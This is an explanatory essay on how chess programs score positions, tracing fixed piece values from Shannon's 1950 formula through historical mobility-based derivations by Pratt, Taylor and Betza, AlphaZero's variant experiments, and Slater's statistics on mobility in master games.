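# Why fixed piece values in game-playing programs only approximate mobility and position

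## How a program scores a position it cannot play out

Chess programs choose a move by looking some way ahead and giving a number to each position where they stop. From the first designs of the late 1940s until neural networks took over around 2020, the largest part of that number came from fixed *piece values*: 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or a knight, and 1 for a pawn. A knight in the middle of an empty board has eight moves and a knight in the corner has two, yet both count as 3. Any player would rather have the first knight, so the fixed value is wrong for at least one of them. How much this error matters depends on what the number is used for.

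### Game value

Chess involves no chance or hidden information, and its rules bring every game to an end. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon concluded from this that every position belongs to one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. This class is the position's *game value*, the result if both sides play perfectly from there. Shannon remarked that two perfect players would look at the board and, without making a move, either agree to a draw or have one side resign.

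To find the game value, a program would have to follow every line of play to its end and work backwards from the results. Shannon estimated that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives $(10^3)^{40} = 10^{120}$ lines. At one line per microsecond, the program would need more than $10^{90}$ years to calculate its first move. Storing the right move for every position is no more practical. Shannon put the number of positions at roughly $10^{43}$, and Tromp later estimated nearly fifty times as many in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, using a random sample of two million positions that he and others tested for legality.

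Small endings are the exception, because free tables now give the result under best play for positions with up to seven of the 32 pieces that start a game, counting kings and pawns. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, by revoof, announced these tables on the chess site Lichess. In February 2026, Lichess added a large subset of practical eight-piece positions, which fill 63 tebibytes (*Op1*).

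Some games, unlike chess, have a known formula for telling exactly whether a position is won or lost. Shannon gave the example of Nim, where players take matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under the other, and every column holds an even number of ones, the player about to move has lost. This is the case for piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches (01, 10 and 11). A machine with such a formula can play without error by looking only one move ahead. Shannon doubted that anyone would ever find a simple and exact formula for chess, because the rules are so arbitrary and complicated.

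### Searching a few moves and then estimating

His substitute was to search a few moves deep and score the positions reached with an *evaluation function*, which estimates a position's value without playing it out. Helmert (2026), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, defines it very loosely, as any function that assigns a real number to each position. By convention, positive numbers favour White. *Minimax search* then carries the scores back to the present position, assuming that each side picks the move best for itself, so White chooses the highest score and Black the lowest.

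Suppose the material is level and White is considering two moves, each with two replies. The scores here are invented.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Queen takes a guarded pawn | Pawn takes queen | −8 |
| Queen takes a guarded pawn | Black misses it and castles | +1 |
| Rook goes to an open file | Black's rook does the same | 0 |
| Rook goes to an open file | Black's king steps into the corner | +0.4 |

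After Black's best reply, the capture scores −8 for White and the rook move scores 0, so White moves the rook. A program that scored positions immediately after White's move would compare +1 for the capture with +0.4 for the rook move, choose the capture, and lose its queen.

Deeper searches repeat the same alternation of highest and lowest, and the work grows quickly. By Shannon's count, three moves by each side produce about $10^9$ positions, which would take more than 16 minutes to evaluate at a microsecond each. An evaluation function therefore has to be fast as well as accurate. Much of the appeal of fixed piece values is that a program can add up a few constants very quickly and use the time saved to search further ahead.

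### Shannon's formula

The evaluation function that Shannon offered as an illustration is the ancestor of most that followed:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{score} = {} & 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,\Delta B + 3\,\Delta N + \Delta P \\
& - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + \tfrac{1}{10}\,\Delta M + \dots
\end{aligned}
$$

$\Delta$ means White's count minus Black's, so $\Delta Q$ is 1 when White has one more queen than Black. $N$ stands for knights, since $K$ is the king. The first line adds up the fixed values of White's king, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns and subtracts Black's total. Chess programmers call this difference the *material balance*. The king's value of 200 is an artificial way to include checkmate in the sum. A side's other pieces and pawns total 39 at the start of the game, so a program that uses the formula will give up anything to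 save its king. The other piece values are far older than computers; Helmert cites Lolli's chess book of 1763.

The second line holds *positional terms*, which depend on where the pieces stand. Each pawn weakness lowers a side's score by half a pawn. $D$ counts doubled pawns (two of one colour on the same file), $S$ counts backward pawns (left behind by their neighbours and unable to advance safely), and $I$ counts isolated pawns (no friendly pawn on the files next to them). $M$ is *mobility*, here the number of legal moves one side has in the position, and each move adds a tenth of a pawn. Shannon described the 0.5 and the 0.1 as his own rough estimates. The dots stand for terms he left out, many of which he lists in his appendix, including rooks on open files, advanced knights, pins and attacks on the squares around the king.

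An endgame shows how the sum works. White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a bishop on c4 and pawns on a6, f7, g7 and h6. (Letters name the files and numbers the ranks.)

| Term | White | Black | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks | 1 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| Bishops | 0 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Pawns | 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Weak pawns | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
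| Legal moves | 19 | 17 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| **Total** | | | | **+1.7** |

The weak pawn is the isolated one on a6. White has 19 moves, 12 by the rook, 6 by the pawns and only one by the king, because Black's bishop covers f1. If it were Black's turn, Black would have 17 moves, 8 by the bishop, 6 by the pawns and 3 by the king. The fixed piece values contribute 1.0 to the total and the positional terms 0.7. The position has eleven pieces, too many for the tables to show whether White can force a win.

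The positional share is large here because the material is nearly level, but Kaindl reported in *Minimaxing* (1988) that the material term was by far the dominant one in working programs. Later hand-written evaluations kept Shannon's design and added terms. Cafiero's *Chess* (2026) reprints an evaluation from Stockfish, the leading open-source program. That evaluation has separate entries for piece values, the squares the pieces stand on, pawns, mobility, threats, space and the king.

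A sum of this kind assumes that each feature contributes the same amount whatever the others are, which Helmert calls "usually wrong but acceptable". White's rook adds 5 to the total even if White's own pawns shut it in, though the mobility term subtracts a tenth of a pawn for each missing move.

Shannon wrote that the side with the larger total has the better position "other things being equal", and he put an exclamation mark after the phrase. He said such principles have only "a kind of statistical validity", and he thought one could probably find counterexamples to every one of them. On this reading, the values 9, 5, 3, 3 and 1 summarise a great many games but are not guaranteed to hold in any particular position.

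Shannon also restricted when the formula applies. When White's queen takes Black's queen, White is a queen ahead for exactly one move, until Black recaptures. Shannon considered the formula meaningless in the middle of such an exchange, so he applied it only in a *quiet position*, one with no capture or other forcing sequence in progress. He sketched a crude test, under which a position is not quiet if a lower-valued piece attacks a higher-valued one, if a piece has more attackers than defenders, or if certain checks are available. The test therefore relies on the piece values itself. The program should keep searching until the position passes, for at least two moves and at most about ten. Programs still search captures more deeply than other moves for this reason, but any stopping point leaves room for the horizon effect, in which a program postpones a loss until after its search ends and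 so fails to count it.

### What the score is meant to express

It is hard to say what a score such as +1.7 measures. Abramson and Korf (1987), in *A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions*, found that textbooks described a position's "worth", "merit", "strength" or "promise" without defining these terms. Kaindl wrote a year later that the field had no satisfactory theory of what the numbers mean.

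One school treats the score as an estimate of the game value, so the best evaluation function is the one closest to the result of perfect play. Abramson and Korf objected that nobody can check this outside the endgame, because checking requires the search that the estimate is meant to avoid. Larger endgame tables now allow checking with a few more pieces on the board. The game value can only be a win, draw or loss, but the score has a continuous range. Shannon defended this range because a player who is a queen ahead may have an easy win and a player who is a pawn ahead a very difficult one, although perfect players would treat both positions as won.

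His defence suggests a different meaning for the score, the chance of winning between players who make mistakes. Michie (1981) formalised this idea in *A Theory of Evaluative Comments in Chess with a Note on Minimaxing*. In his model, each position has both a game value and an expected utility, which is the average result under fallible play. He used the two together to explain why commentators distinguish a "drawn" position from a "balanced" one. Jansen observed in *Using Knowledge About the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* that a player can do better than the game value only if the opponent errs. Because some opponents err more than others, a position's expected utility depends on who is playing.

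Abramson and Korf assumed players with no skill at all and defined a position's score as the average result if both sides move at random from there on. This definition is precise, and a program can estimate the score by sampling random games. In Othello, with neither player looking ahead, a program that chose moves by this estimate beat one that used a standard hand-written evaluation by 48 games to 2. The winning program sometimes took an hour to choose a move, and Abramson and Korf did not claim that its opponent was among the best. Still, the result suggests that a position has some strength that doesn't depend on the players' skill and that random play can reveal.

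Modern programs score a position by the chance of winning. In Stockfish, a score of +1.0 used to mean an extra pawn. According to its documentation, it now means a 50% chance of winning against another copy of Stockfish at a set speed. The change came in November 2022, two years after a neural network was added to the evaluation and made the score depend less directly on material. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022) explains that the score corresponding to a 50% chance had drifted from 113 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) in June 2020 to 167 in July 2022. Stockfish's developers have to keep refitting the scale, most recently on 1 September 2026, with about 109 million positions from its own games. Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a neural network, now predicts wins, draws and losses separately, as LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains. Until July 2019,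 its networks counted a draw as half a win, which gave a dead draw and a wild but even position the same score of one half.

A program can pick a move without either of these meanings, though. Minimax search only compares scores, so only the order of the positions matters. According to Oregon State University's course notes, any transformation that preserves this order also preserves the program's behaviour. Multiplying every weight in Shannon's formula by 100 therefore leaves the program's play unchanged. Changing the ratios between the weights can alter it: if only the bishop's value rises from 3 to 3.5, giving up a bishop for three pawns goes from an even trade to a loss of half a pawn. But judging whether one ranking is better than another requires a standard, which has to come from game values or from results. Abramson and Korf considered playing two evaluation functions against each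 other, but found that this tests whole programs, since the winner at one search depth may lose at another.

The material balance is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal one cares about. A proxy is useful as long as it rises and falls with the goal, but it tends to stop doing so once someone optimises it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Shannon's formula has a separate mobility term, yet the fixed values may already include some mobility, since the pieces with high values are generally the ones that can reach many squares on an average board. What does a fixed piece value stand in for, then, and when does the substitution fail?

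## Deriving piece values from the squares a piece can reach

The most likely basis for piece values is reach, the number of squares that a piece attacks. On an empty board, a queen attacks more squares than a rook from any starting square, and a rook attacks more than a knight. The usual piece values may therefore reflect little more than the average number of squares each piece attacks. This is easy to test because anyone can calculate a piece's reach from the rules without studying any games.

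### Reach on an empty board

A knight alone on the board attacks 2 squares from each of the 4 corners, 3 from each of the 8 squares beside the corners, 4 from each of another 20 squares, 6 from each of another 16, and 8 from each of the 16 in the middle. The total over all 64 squares is 336, and the average, 5.25, is the knight's *empty-board mobility*. Shannon's mobility term is instead a count of the legal moves in one particular position.

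A formula saves the counting. In any given direction, a jump of $x$ files and $y$ ranks stays on the board from $(8-x)(8-y)$ of the 64 squares. For a piece that can make the jump in $N$ directions, The Chess Variant Pages' *Factors that Contribute to Piece Values* therefore gives

$$
\text{empty-board mobility} = \frac{(8-x)(8-y)}{64}\times N .
$$

A knight can jump in eight directions, so it attacks an average of $\frac{7\times 6}{64}\times 8 = 5.25$ squares, as before. A rook or bishop can be treated as a piece that jumps 1 to 7 squares in each of four directions. The rook's average is $4\times\frac{7+6+5+4+3+2+1}{8} = 14$, and it attacks 14 squares from anywhere on an empty board. The bishop's average is $4\times\frac{49+36+25+16+9+4+1}{64} = 8.75$, with 7 squares attacked from the edge and 13 from the centre. The queen combines the two, so its average is 22.75.

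If the knight is worth 3, these averages make the bishop worth 5, the rook 8 and the queen 13. The order is right, but the values for the long-range pieces are far too high. A program using them would trade two knights for a rook, which loses the equivalent of a pawn on the usual scale.

According to The Chess Variant Pages, some books took a shortcut and counted only the squares a piece attacks from the centre of the board. The knight attacks 8 squares from there, the bishop 13, the rook 14 and the queen 27, which scales to 3, 4.9, 5.3 and 10.1. For the rook and queen, these values are closer to the customary ones than those from averaging over the whole board, even though the centre count is a worse measure of reach. The knight's count rises from an average of 5.25 to 8 while the rook's stays at 14, so one error partly cancels another. Agreement with the customary values is therefore weak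 evidence for a method.

### Taylor's safe checks

H. M. Taylor published the empty-board calculation in 1876 as a probability problem. He asked how likely a piece is to be giving check if it and the enemy king are placed at random on two different squares. The king is equally likely to stand on any of the other 63 squares, so the probability is the average number of squares the piece can reach divided by 63. This is 1/12 for the knight, 5/36 for the bishop, 2/9 for the rook and 13/36 for the queen, the same 3:5:8:13 ratio as before.

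A refinement counts only *safe* checks, in which the king can't take the piece. This excludes checks from squares next to the king. A knight never checks from those squares, so it keeps its full 5.25. The rook loses an average of 3.5 squares and drops to 10.5, the bishop loses 3.0625 and drops to 5.6875, and the queen drops to 16.1875. If the knight is worth 3, the bishop is worth 3.25, the rook 6 and the queen 9.25. These values are a large improvement, except for the rook's.

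The result has reached computer chess with the wrong numbers. Chess Programming Wiki's *Point Value* reproduces a passage in which the statistician Jack Good gives the ratios for safe checks as 12, 14, 22 and 40, but the calculation gives 12, 13, 24 and 37. Good's numbers are roughly the values in Howard Staunton's nineteenth-century chess handbook, which earlier writers had compared with Taylor's. The mix-up makes the method look better than it is, especially for the rook.

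Good still called the refinement "artificial", which seems fair. In a real game, enemy pieces other than the king can capture the checking piece, and a friendly piece can protect it from the king. It is also unclear why a rook's value should depend so heavily on checks, when a rook mostly attacks and defends other things.

### Reach on a crowded board

Counting the squares a piece can reach on an empty board exaggerates the mobility of rooks, bishops and queens, because in a game other pieces block their lines. The count is correct for knights, which jump over other pieces. *A Better Way to Calculate Mobility*, on The Chess Variant Pages, describes how Ralph Betza, a designer of chess variants, corrected for this in the mid-1970s. He weighted each square by the chance that the piece can get there.

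Suppose that every square is empty with probability $p$, independently of the others. To attack a square at distance $d$, a rook needs the $d-1$ squares in between to be empty. The target itself may be occupied, because attacking an enemy piece or guarding a friendly one is useful work. Betza accordingly credits a rook in the starting position with a reach of two squares, although it has no legal move: it guards the pawn in front of it and the knight beside it. The averages over the whole board are

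$$
R = 4\sum_{d=1}^{7}\frac{8-d}{8}\,p^{\,d-1},
\qquad
B = 4\sum_{d=1}^{7}\left(\frac{8-d}{8}\right)^{2}p^{\,d-1}.
$$

With $p = 0.7$, the sums run as follows.

| Distance | Chance that the path is clear | Rook, empty board | Rook, crowded | Bishop, empty board | Bishop, crowded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 3.5 | 3.500 | 3.0625 | 3.063 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 3.0 | 2.100 | 2.2500 | 1.575 |
| 3 | 0.490 | 2.5 | 1.225 | 1.5625 | 0.766 |
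| 4 | 0.343 | 2.0 | 0.686 | 1.0000 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 1.5 | 0.360 | 0.5625 | 0.135 |
| 6 | 0.168 | 1.0 | 0.168 | 0.2500 | 0.042 |
| 7 | 0.118 | 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.0625 | 0.007 |
| **Total** | | **14** | **8.10** | **8.75** | **5.93** |

The queen gets 14.03, the sum of the rook and bishop totals. If the values are scaled so that a knight is worth 3, the bishop is worth 3.4, the rook 4.6 and the queen 8.0, close to the customary 3, 5 and 9. Most of the correction comes from distant squares. A rook keeps its full credit for adjacent squares but loses nearly nine tenths of its credit for squares seven steps away.

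Taylor's refinement does the reverse, excluding the adjacent squares and counting the distant ones at full value. The two methods discount different squares, but both give values close to the customary scale because they lower the values of the sliding pieces but not the knight's. We therefore can't use the fit to determine which explanation is right.

Betza's calculation also depends on $p$, which has to be chosen. The results below use several values of $p$, with the knight's value fixed at 3.

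| Chance that a square is empty | Pieces on the board | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| 0.7 | about 19 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| 0.75 | 16 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 8.6 |
| 1 | none in the way | 5.0 | 8.0 | 13.0 |

At the start of a game, when half the squares are full, the bishop's calculated value is below the knight's, and the rook's is barely above the knight's. Betza thought these values much too low because the board doesn't stay half full for long. He preferred to assume that two thirds to 70% of the squares are empty, as they are after 9 to 13 captures. He thought it reasonable to favour the opening and middlegame, when most games are decided, while giving the endgame some weight.

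Betza, however, found the figure by trial and error. In *Ideal Values and Practical Values (part 4)*, he writes that he tried many percentages and "simply chose the value that gave results that I liked". He called the procedure "highly unscientific" but kept using it because it worked pretty well. One of his more exact choices, 0.68275, puts the rook at 4.5 when the knight is 3. The Chess Variant Pages list that rook value beside the standard 5 as the one preferred by Rudolf Spielmann, a master famous for his attacks.

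No single value of $p$ quite reproduces the whole scale. If one did, the fit could be informative even though $p$ was tuned, because adjusting one number would have matched three ratios. The bishop is worth 3 when $p$ is about 0.6, the rook is worth 5 at about 0.75, and the queen is worth 9 at about 0.78. Those values correspond to boards with roughly 26, 16 and 14 pieces. The method gets the general shape of the scale right and explains why the sliding pieces are worth much less than their reach on an empty board would suggest, but the second digit of its results carries little information.

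The assumption that squares are occupied independently is also false. For a rook in the corner of a half-full board, the formula gives a reach of almost 4 squares, double the 2 that such a rook attacks at the start of a game. Pieces aren't placed at random, and a player's own pawns begin directly in front of the rooks.

Betza also noticed that a rook's reach grows as pieces leave the board, so a rook should be worth more than its present reach indicates. He wondered whether this might explain Spielmann's low values, since Spielmann played for mate and cared less about endgames. But in Betza's own experience, Spielmann's values were correct in the endgame too, until the board became very empty, so he dropped the idea.

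### Where the customary scale came from

The customary scale is the target for all these calculations. Similar values go back at least to the eighteenth century, but the exact set 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9 may be more recent. Winter's *The Value of the Chess Pieces* reports that the chess historian Robert John McCrary traced the set to Reuben Fine's *Chess the Easy Way* of 1942 and asked whether anyone knew of an earlier publication. Fine based his table partly on practice and partly on the elementary checkmates: a king and rook can force mate against a lone king, but a king with one bishop or knight cannot. He offered it for rough calculation only. In the decade before, leading players such as Capablanca had mostly discussed exchanges case by case instead of giving a single scale.

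Writers before Fine used slightly different numbers. The most influential scale came from an 1817 edition of the chess writer Philidor's work, apparently prepared by Peter Pratt. After 40 pages of mathematical analysis, Pratt valued the knight at 3.05, the bishop at 3.5, the rook at 5.48 and the queen at 9.94. He suggested rounding these figures, but Staunton and the world champion Wilhelm Steinitz reprinted them with every decimal. McCrary regards them as the ancestor of the modern scale.

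Pratt was averaging reach over the board by 1805, some seventy years before Taylor. By then he had published a scale that gave the bishop 9.75, the rook 15 and the queen 23.75. Each figure is exactly one more than the average number of squares the piece can reach on an empty board, so he must have counted the square it stands on as well. The same rule gives the knight 6.25, so the 9.25 on Winter's page looks like a slip. Another of Pratt's scales gives the bishop 14, the rook 15 and the queen 28, each one more than the number of squares the piece can reach from the centre.

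Later writers assumed Staunton's figures came from playing experience and used them to check Taylor's results. If the figures were Pratt's, those writers were comparing two calculations that had both begun with counting squares. The comparison still has some value because Pratt's 1817 analysis weighed several factors besides reach, but it is less independent than it seems.

Other estimates draw less on Pratt. The *Handbuch*, the standard German manual of the nineteenth century, gives the bishop and knight about 3.5 pawns each, the rook 5.7 and the queen 10.3. Emanuel Lasker, then world champion, published a scale in 1905 that he said came from his experience of hard-fought games. Mac Hack, a 1967 program, used 3.25 for the knight, 3.5 for the bishop, 5 for the rook and 9.75 for the queen, according to Chess Programming Wiki. The next table scales each set of values so that the knight is worth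 3, for comparison with the calculations.

| Scale | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-board mobility | 5.0 | 8.0 | 13.0 |
| Safe checks | 3.25 | 6.0 | 9.25 |
| Crowded-board mobility, $p = 0.7$ | 3.4 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Pratt, 1817 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 9.8 |
| *Handbuch* | 3.0 | 4.9 | 8.8 |
| Lasker, 1905 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Fine, 1942 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Mac Hack, 1967 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 9.0 |

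Crowded-board mobility puts the bishop and rook within the range of the five practical scales. Its queen is lower than all of them.

### What reach leaves out

The queen's value comes out low whatever $p$ is chosen. On any board, a queen attacks exactly the squares that a rook and a bishop on the same square would attack between them, so a calculation based on reach must make its value the sum of theirs. Players value the queen more highly. On Fine's scale it is worth 9, while a rook and a bishop together are worth 8. Betza attributes the difference to the queen's eight directions of movement. When a rook moves along a file, it still attacks along that file and gains new targets only to the left and right. A queen making the same move gains new lines in six directions, so it has a much better chance of attacking two things at once.

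Pawns are a bigger gap in this method. They move straight ahead but capture diagonally, they can never retreat, and they turn into another piece on the last rank. Betza's table of average mobility has only a question mark for the pawn, so the knight's value of 3 in all these calculations comes from custom. Reach gives the ratio of a rook's value to a knight's, but not how many pawns either is worth, which is often what a player has to decide.

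Promotion accounts for much of a pawn's value. In shatranj, the medieval form of chess, a pawn could become only a ferz, which moves one square diagonally, and masters valued a knight at 5 pawns. A modern pawn can become a queen, and a knight is worth 3 pawns. Betza infers that promotion to a powerful piece supplies about a third of the pawn's present value. His figures imply slightly more if the knight's value hasn't changed, because the pawn has then risen from a fifth of a knight to a third, and that increase is two fifths of its present value. Some of the increase may come from the pawn's double first step, which shatranj also lacked. Charles Check's guide of 1818, which Winter quotes, put a pawn at 8 for attack and defence alone and at 15 with its chance of promotion, which makes promotion nearly half the total.

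A bishop spends the whole game on squares of one colour, and its average of 5.93 attacked squares doesn't account for the half of the board it can never visit. Betza considers this a mild handicap, but he thinks a piece that can visit only a quarter of the squares has a serious one. He also considers a piece that can only move forwards, and can't promote, much weaker than its count of squares implies. A piece that can't force mate with only its king to help is also worth less for that reason, which Fine's table already took into account.

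The king shows how uncertain such judgements are. It attacks 6.56 squares on average, which makes it worth 3.75 on the scale where the knight is 3. As a fighting piece, it rates below a knight in Check's guide and above one in Lasker's scale. In The Chess Variant Pages' *Values*, Betza recalls that he rated a king that can be captured like any other piece below a knight in 1991, but above one in 1994, once he had worked out how to use it. An ordinary king also may not step onto an attacked square, and its reach on an empty board doesn't account for that restriction.

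Even an accurate count of squares wouldn't convert directly into value. Betza compared the wazir, which moves one square along a rank or file, with the alfil, which jumps two squares diagonally. The wazir can reach an average of 3.5 squares and the alfil 2.25, but he found that adding either move to another piece raises its value by the same amount. He suspects that small differences in mobility don't matter until they pass some threshold, and that a stronger piece loses part of its advantage because it has to run from weaker attackers. He concludes that the method measures a piece's mobility, which is a large part of its value but not all of it.

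In a nineteenth-century paper that Winter describes, Biddle derived piece values from reach by treating a piece's value $V$ as the product of its value in attack, $A$, and its value in defence. A less valuable piece makes a better defender, so Biddle took the defensive value to be proportional to average reach $M$ and inversely proportional to $V$. In suitable units this gives $V = A\times M/V$, or $V^2 = AM$. Taking the square root narrows the gaps between the pieces, and the results were 2.89 for the knight, 3.53 for the bishop, 5.84 for the rook and 10 for the queen. The pawn came out at 0.5, which suggests that the scheme handled pawns no better than the other schemes did.

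### Changing the rules

If mobility is a large part of value, changing how a piece moves should change what it is worth. Human players would need decades to settle the piece values in a new game, so Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, used AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learns a game from its rules alone by playing against itself. They trained it from scratch on ordinary chess and on nine variants, each with one small change to the rules, and had every trained version play 10,000 games against itself at one second per move. For variety, the program chose its first 20 half-moves partly at random.

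They then tried to predict the results of these games from the pieces on the board and nothing else. For each position, let $d_P$ be the number of pawns belonging to the player to move minus the number belonging to the opponent, and likewise for the other pieces. The prediction is

$$
g = \tanh\left(w_0 + w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q\right),
$$

where the function tanh squeezes any sum into the range between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). A fitting procedure chose the weights $w$ that made the average squared difference between prediction and result as small as possible. Dividing every weight by the pawn's weight gives values in pawns. The same kind of fit works on human games, but these values had no human games or traditional scale behind them.

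| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| No castling in the first 10 moves | 3.14 | 3.40 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
| Players may capture their own pieces | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns never move two squares | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
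| Pawns may also step back | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawns may move two squares from the second or third rank | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.30 |
| Pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may also step sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The row for ordinary chess is the best independent support so far for the customary scale, since a program that had never seen a human game produced values close to it. The largest change is in the last row, where pawns can also move sideways and a knight is worth only 1.8 pawns. Knights move exactly as before in that variant, but the pawn, which is the unit of measurement, has become more valuable, so every other piece is worth fewer pawns. If the knight's value is held at 3, the bishop, rook and queen are worth 3.3, 5.5 and 9.3 in ordinary chess and 3.3, 5.0 and 9.9 with sideways pawns, so their proportions stay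 roughly the same. The pawn rises from 0.98 to 1.67, a gain of about 70%.

The program's play was consistent with these numbers. With sideways pawns, it often gave up a bishop or knight for two pawns, which is normally a poor trade in ordinary chess.

It is harder to determine how much of the gain comes from mobility itself, because a more mobile pawn may also promote more easily. When pawns could move two squares from anywhere, 28.7% of the fast games included a promotion by such a move. The variant with backward steps separates the two effects better, since stepping back doesn't bring a pawn closer to the last rank. In that variant, the knight's value falls from 3.05 to 2.65 pawns, so the pawn gained about 15% relative to the knight. Some of this gain could still be indirect, because players can advance pawns more boldly when they can bring them back.

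Small changes in the table deserve less trust, since it gives no margins of error. Counting stalemate as a win doesn't change how any piece moves, but the rook's value drops by 0.87 of a pawn, almost as much as when pawns can step back. Perhaps an extra pawn is worth more when a drawn endgame becomes a win. Removing the pawn's double step should lower the pawn's value and raise the other pieces' values relative to it, but only the queen's rises, and only slightly. Tomašev and colleagues describe the values in this variant and in those without new pawn moves as similar to ordinary chess, which is accurate for knights and bishops but less so for rooks. A shift of half a pawn in the rook's value may mean nothing, but when pawns can move sideways, every other piece's value falls by between 38% and 47%, which is much too large a change to dismiss for lack of error margins.

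The researchers warn against treating any of the values as definitive. AlphaZero's games are less varied than human games and usually longer, partly because its training gave it no reason to win quickly. Values also differ with the stage of the game and the type of position. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, the 2022 magazine version of the study, therefore offers the numbers only to help new players make sense of exchanges.

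## Counting moves directly as a measure of advantage

A rook's fixed value is the same whether it stands on an open file or is shut in behind its own pawns, but a program can tell the two cases apart by counting the rook's moves. Counting takes time because the program must first generate the moves, which is much of the work of searching further ahead. The count is worth the time only if a lead in moves helps to predict who will win.

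### Slater's master games

Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, tested this on games that masters played between 1914 and the 1930s. Eliot Slater was a psychiatrist, and he was responding to Shannon's design. He valued each kind of position by its results. If White won $w$ of the games that reached it, Black won $b$ and $d$ were drawn, its value was

$$
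f = \frac{w-b}{w+d+b},
$$

which runs from −1 (Black always wins) to +1 (White always wins).

By move 20, one player had won material in only 98 of 350 games, so a program that counted only material would have scored the position as level in the other 72%. An extra pawn at move 20 was worth +0.27 when White had it and −0.21 when Black had it. Slater called material gains "highly decisive", which seems too strong for a single pawn. If a third of the games are drawn, +0.27 means White wins about 47 games in a hundred and Black wins 20.

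Slater then took 380 games in which the material was still level at move 20. (They must come from a larger set than the 350, which had only 252 such games.) He compared the results with White's advantage in mobility, $M$, and found that the points lay close to a straight line:

$$
f = 0.086 + 1.658\,M .
$$

The constant 0.086 is White's advantage when both sides have the same number of moves, presumably from moving first. The surviving web text of the paper defines $M$ as White's number of legal moves minus Black's, but gives its limits as −1 and +1. A lead of two moves would already exceed those limits, so Slater probably divided the difference by the total number of moves. With 33 moves for White and 27 for Black, $M$ would then be $6/60 = 0.1$ and $f$ would be 0.25, nearly the same as for an extra white pawn. The linear formula can only hold for modest leads, since $f$ passes +1 when $M$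 reaches 0.55.

On this reading, Slater's figures also imply how many moves a pawn is worth. The average of his two pawn values is 0.24, which corresponds to an $M$ of 0.145, or a lead of about nine moves when the players have 60 between them. Shannon had guessed ten moves to a pawn. The two estimates are close, but the agreement depends on the reconstructed definition of $M$ and on a pawn value that comes from at most 98 games.

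To test how well mobility predicts individual games, Slater ranked them by $M$ at move 20 and counted the errors. He wrote that random guessing would produce 89 points of error per hundred games. This figure makes sense if mistaking a win for a draw counts as one point and mistaking a win for a loss counts as two. If wins, draws and losses are equally common, there are nine equally likely combinations of guess and result. Three are correct, four are wrong by one point and two are wrong by two, so the average error per game is $\frac{4+4}{9} = 0.89$.

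| Method | Error per hundred games |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 89 |
| Calling every game a draw | 67 |
| Mobility at move 20 | 63 |
| Mobility and material at move 20 | 55 |

Slater didn't include the second row, which follows from the same scoring. Calling every game a draw is never wrong by more than one point, so it does nearly as well as mobility, although it doesn't distinguish good positions from bad ones. Slater called the method's efficiency "rather low". He doubted that anyone could improve it much, because players throw away won positions after move 20. He estimated from Alekhine's notes on tournament games that such mistakes alone account for about 40 points per hundred. If so, even a perfect judge of the position would make many errors, and mobility and material together remove 34 of the 49 avoidable points.

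### Does mobility cause the advantage?

Slater thought that mobility might replace many of the positional terms on Shannon's list, such as the bonus for a rook on an open file. He argued that it also underlies much of what players describe in vaguer words. "Development", or bringing pieces off their starting squares, is largely a gain in mobility. The player with more moves nearly always has the "initiative", and "having the attack" means being able to use that extra mobility aggressively. He gave a figure for only one such concept, control of space, measured by the squares in the opponent's half that a player can deny to the opponent. It had a correlation of 0.83 with mobility. The other claims rest on his judgement as a player.

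Slater concluded that a program might play tolerably if it handled immediate tactics and otherwise maximised its lead in available moves. MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing were among those who responded in *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper*. Turing accepted that mobility was a useful measure of who stood better in normal play, but denied that players should therefore try to maximise it. He compared this reasoning to studying the laundry of men in various positions and deciding that the way to get ahead in life is to send a large number of shirts to the wash.

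Slater replied that a lead in moves usually appears several moves before any other sign of advantage, so it can't merely be a product of the advantage. In 78 decisive games, he had found that the winners had a consistent lead in moves that grew as the game went on. But the order of events doesn't settle the matter, because a stronger player's good decisions could produce both the early lead and the later win without having anything to do with counting moves. The games were also between masters who weren't trying to maximise the count, so the games can't show what would happen if a player did.

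Stumpers raised a different objection, that too much stress on mobility would return chess to the classical school of the master Siegbert Tarrasch. In the 1920s, players such as Réti and Alekhine had shown that extra space and mobility also bring responsibilities. In the opening known as Alekhine's Defence, Black's knight moves around the board without making Black any more mobile. Slater thought this might be a passing fashion.

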